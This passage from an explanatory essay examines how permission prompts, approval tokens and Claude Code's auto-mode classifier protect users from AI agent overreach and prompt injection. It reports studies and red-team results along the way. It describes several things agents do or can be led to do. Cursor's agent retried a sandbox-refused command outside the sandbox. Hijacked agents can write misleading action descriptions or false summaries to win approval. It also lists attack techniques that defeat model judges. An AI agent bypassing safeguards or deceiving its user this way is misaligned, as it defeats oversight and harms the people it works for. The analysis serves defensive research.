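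One remedy is to ask fewer, better-chosen questions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages.

| Who decided what to ask | Overreaching actions approved when asked |
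|---|---|
| Nobody: the software asked about all 18 actions | 40.3% |
| A model, which picked ten actions, including all seven overreaching ones | 46.1% |
| The participants, who set a rule for each of four kinds of action | 66.8% |

Being asked less often didn't make people more careful. The third group could have set its rules to "allow" or "never" in advance, but chose "ask" for 81% of them and then approved most requests. Its figure isn't strictly comparable, because these participants saw only the requests covered by their own "ask" rules. Some of the seven actions were also mild, such as calling the airport to confirm the flight. Nearly everyone approved that call, and some would not have regretted it.

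People who tire of permission prompts can turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them.

### A separate approval for each exception

If the software reuses a user's answer for later requests, approving one request can be as risky as approving a whole tool. A user who lets a coding agent download a library from a new site may also be allowing it to upload her code there later.

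NVIDIA's red team therefore recommends that every exception to the isolation rules need its own approval: "Allow-once / run-many is not an adequate control." But this produces more approval requests, and people answer them worse as they accumulate. To keep exceptions rare, NVIDIA would let the agent work freely in its own folder and use a short list of approved sites, so that the user decides only unforeseen cases. NVIDIA wants some sensitive locations blocked whatever the user answers, so a is zero for those.

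Software can also tie an approval to the request it was meant for. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026), a single-author draft, presents a token that records who approved an action, which agent, session, tool and arguments the approval covers, and when it expires. In tests on Claude Code, the token stopped agents from using an approval that a person had given to a different agent or in an earlier session.

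*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that agents are designed to look for another path after a denial, which is useful when that path avoids sensitive data. It is less useful when the path bypasses the protection. Researchers at Forever Security found that after Cursor's sandbox refused a command, the agent tried again without the sandbox, and approval took one keypress, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*. Cursor fixed the flaw on 1 October 2026, three weeks after the researchers reported it.

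Repeated requests favour the attacker. If a person refuses 13.6% of dangerous requests and decides independently each time, an agent that asks twice will get approval at least once about 98% of the time.

### The wording of the question

Even an attentive user can judge only what the permission prompt shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* counts 31 incident reports in which the prompt was uninformative. A request to run a project's setup script, for example, doesn't show what the script contains.

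Wang points out that the permission prompt may include the agent's own description of the action. An attacker who hijacks the agent can influence this description, and so can mislead the user as well as the agent. A hijacked email assistant could describe the forged request to accounts as "reply to a colleague about an invoice". It would be safer for ordinary software to copy the recipient and the full message from the tool call into the prompt, so that the user at least sees what she is sending.

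Even a person who sees the exact command can misjudge what it will do. In one of Wang's tests, a person had approved a command that saves changes to a project's history. The project contained a hook that first added every changed file, so the command also saved private notes that nobody had meant to include. This happened in 9 of 20 runs, without any attacker. Wang had planted the hook, so the result is weak evidence of how often this occurs in ordinary projects. The token didn't prevent the mistake because the command that ran was exactly the one the person had approved.

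Some products, including VS Code and Claude's desktop app, prompt the user once, at the start, to decide whether to trust a whole project folder. Microsoft and Anthropic cited this prompt in declining reports from Forever Security about files that could read the rest of the disk. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, told Help Net Security that everybody clicks "Trust" because an AI tool is unusable otherwise.

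### What auto mode reads and what it can block

If people approve almost every permission request, a model might do better. Claude Code's auto mode gives the decision to a classifier, which is itself a Claude model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the classifier decides.

Many actions never reach the classifier. Tools that only read or search run without a check, and so do edits to files inside the project. Actions covered by the user's own allow rules also skip the classifier, although auto mode suspends rules broad enough to let arbitrary code run. The classifier judges most other actions, including shell commands, web requests, calls to external tools and changes to files outside the project.

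For each of these actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, its descriptions of its tool calls, and everything the tools returned. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside address "for validation". The classifier receives the tool call that would upload the passwords but not the file's text, and it should block the upload because the user didn't request it, regardless of what the file said.

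The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it objects, the second reasons about the same information before deciding. The default instructions contain more than twenty kinds of action to block, among them:

- deleting data irreversibly or sending it outside
- turning off logging, or editing the agent's own permissions
- running code from untrusted sources, or searching for other people's credentials
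- skipping reviews of shared systems

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of evading the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops and asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the session. These limits restrict how often a hijacked agent can try again, but asking the user leaves the final decision to a person who probably approves most requests.

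Anthropic tested the design on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and the classifier missed 17%. In most of those misses, it detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, it missed 5.7%.

In the study with the paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers had refused six of the 116 it missed. They would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, so the two sets of mistakes were slightly correlated. Requiring approval from both would have reduced the misses only from 116 to 110, mainly because the testers refused so few commands.

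The classifier does much worse when the user's permission is unclear. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks in administering computer systems, and compared 253 resulting changes with what the user had authorised. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the changes that exceeded the user's authorisation. More than a third of all the changes never reached the classifier because the agent made them by editing files in the project, which is a gap in complete mediation rather than a mistake in judgement. Of the changes it did examine, the classifier missed 70.3% of the excessive ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. The tasks involved no attacker. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public.

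### None of 720 attempts

Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that a later release extended the default to every plan, and that a project's own settings files can't switch the mode on. To support the change, Anthropic commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs.

The test had 72 scenarios, which Trajectory Labs kept from Anthropic and ran ten times each. A successful attack would have stolen data, committed fraud or phished for credentials. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The table shows how much of the protection came from the approver:

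| Agent | Attacks that succeeded with no approver | With a model as approver |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, latest models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

If the average covers the same three Claude models, 0.09% is about two successes in 2,160 attempts. The agents resisted nearly all the attacks themselves, which left the classifier few to stop. The result is good evidence that h is low against these attacks, but very little evidence about a. The Codex figures are more informative about approvers. OpenAI's reviewing model stopped roughly 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and OpenAI has since released a new version of it.

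Trajectory Labs had also optimised these attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, whereas Nasr and colleagues adapted theirs to the system they were attacking. Ten runs of one scenario also don't count as ten different attacks. If the 72 scenarios were a random sample, about 4% of such attacks could still work.

A separate pilot with Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, tested the classifier more directly. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into recordings of real coding sessions and checked whether auto mode would block them. Auto mode missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Part of the improvement was on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

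Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking the user for permission, but wants more independent confirmation that it resists prompt injection. He also describes a kind of attack that he doubts any version of auto mode could stop. In this attack, the documentation of a third-party software package includes an instruction for the agent to fetch some files with a second, malicious package before running the tests. Installing a package is a normal part of running the tests the user asked for, so nothing in the command itself would lead the classifier to block it.

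Later that month, Rehberger got Claude Code with Opus 5 in auto mode to run an attacker's code after a request to summarise a web page. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that up to 80% of attempts succeeded and that Anthropic told him the behaviour was working as designed. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* points out that the samples were tiny, with three or four successes in five runs. They don't give a reliable rate, but they show that zero in 720 wasn't the true rate for an attacker who adapts. Anthropic's launch announcement for auto mode recommended using it in isolated environments.

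### When an approver adds protection

NVIDIA's red team is more pessimistic about models as judges. In six months of testing agents, it found three general techniques that reliably defeated both system prompt instructions and separate models that checked inputs or outputs: giving a false but plausible context, leading the agent toward the attack in small steps, and hiding the attack in ordinary work such as installing a package. The team demonstrated each technique on several systems but does not report success rates.

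This contradicts Anthropic's results less than it seems to. NVIDIA's testers mostly talked to the agents through chat, as a user would, often claiming to be administrators or to be debugging. A classifier like auto mode's treats the user's messages as evidence of what the agent may do. Withholding tool results from the classifier protects it from instructions planted in a web page, but not from a person who can write to the agent directly or from a prompt that the user has pasted in. NVIDIA and Willison agree about malicious packages.

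An approver adds most when the attacker's text can't reach it:

| Approver | What it judges | How planted text can affect the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Person reading the agent's description | Words the agent wrote | The hijacked agent can write a false description |
| Person reading the exact call | A command or message | The call can look harmless, and she may not read it |
| Model reading the whole conversation | The attacker's text and the agent's reasons | The same text can persuade both models |
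| Auto mode's classifier | The user's messages and the agent's calls | Only through the calls the agent writes |
| An organisation's denylist | The file or address in the request | It can't change the rule's answer |

Auto mode still relies on a trained classifier. A hijacked agent writes the calls that the classifier reads, so it can look for one that seems to fit the user's request. Anthropic acknowledges that an injection that takes over the agent may also get past the classifier. Even the category Anthropic calls "hard denies", which includes sending secrets to an outside destination, depends on the classifier recognising that an action belongs in it.

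A planted instruction could also gain the authority of a real request when one agent passes work to another, because the second agent receives its instructions as if they came from a user. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the first agent hands over the task, while the classifier can still compare the task with what the user asked for, and again when the results come back.

Withholding text from the classifier also has the same drawback as withholding it from a policy writer. When the user asks the assistant to pay her invoices, the classifier sees the three payments but not the invoices, so it can't tell the paper supplier's account from an impostor's.

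Whether an approver helps also depends on the rule it is combined with. Suppose an approver wrongly agrees to 11% of a hijacked agent's requests, as auto mode did with the dangerous commands. If it can override a rule that blocks theft of the private file, the attacker's chance of success rises from 0.05% to about 0.6%. If it instead checks messages that the rules already permit, such as the forged request to accounts, the chance falls from 5% to about 0.55%. It can stop some of these messages because it takes account of what the user wanted, which a list of permitted recipients doesn't.

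People and classifiers that approve tool calls don't check the false summary either, and it can mislead them. Suppose a hijacked assistant falsely tells a user that her manager has approved an invoice, then asks her permission to pay it. She may read the request carefully, see the correct amount and recipient, and approve it because she believes the assistant.
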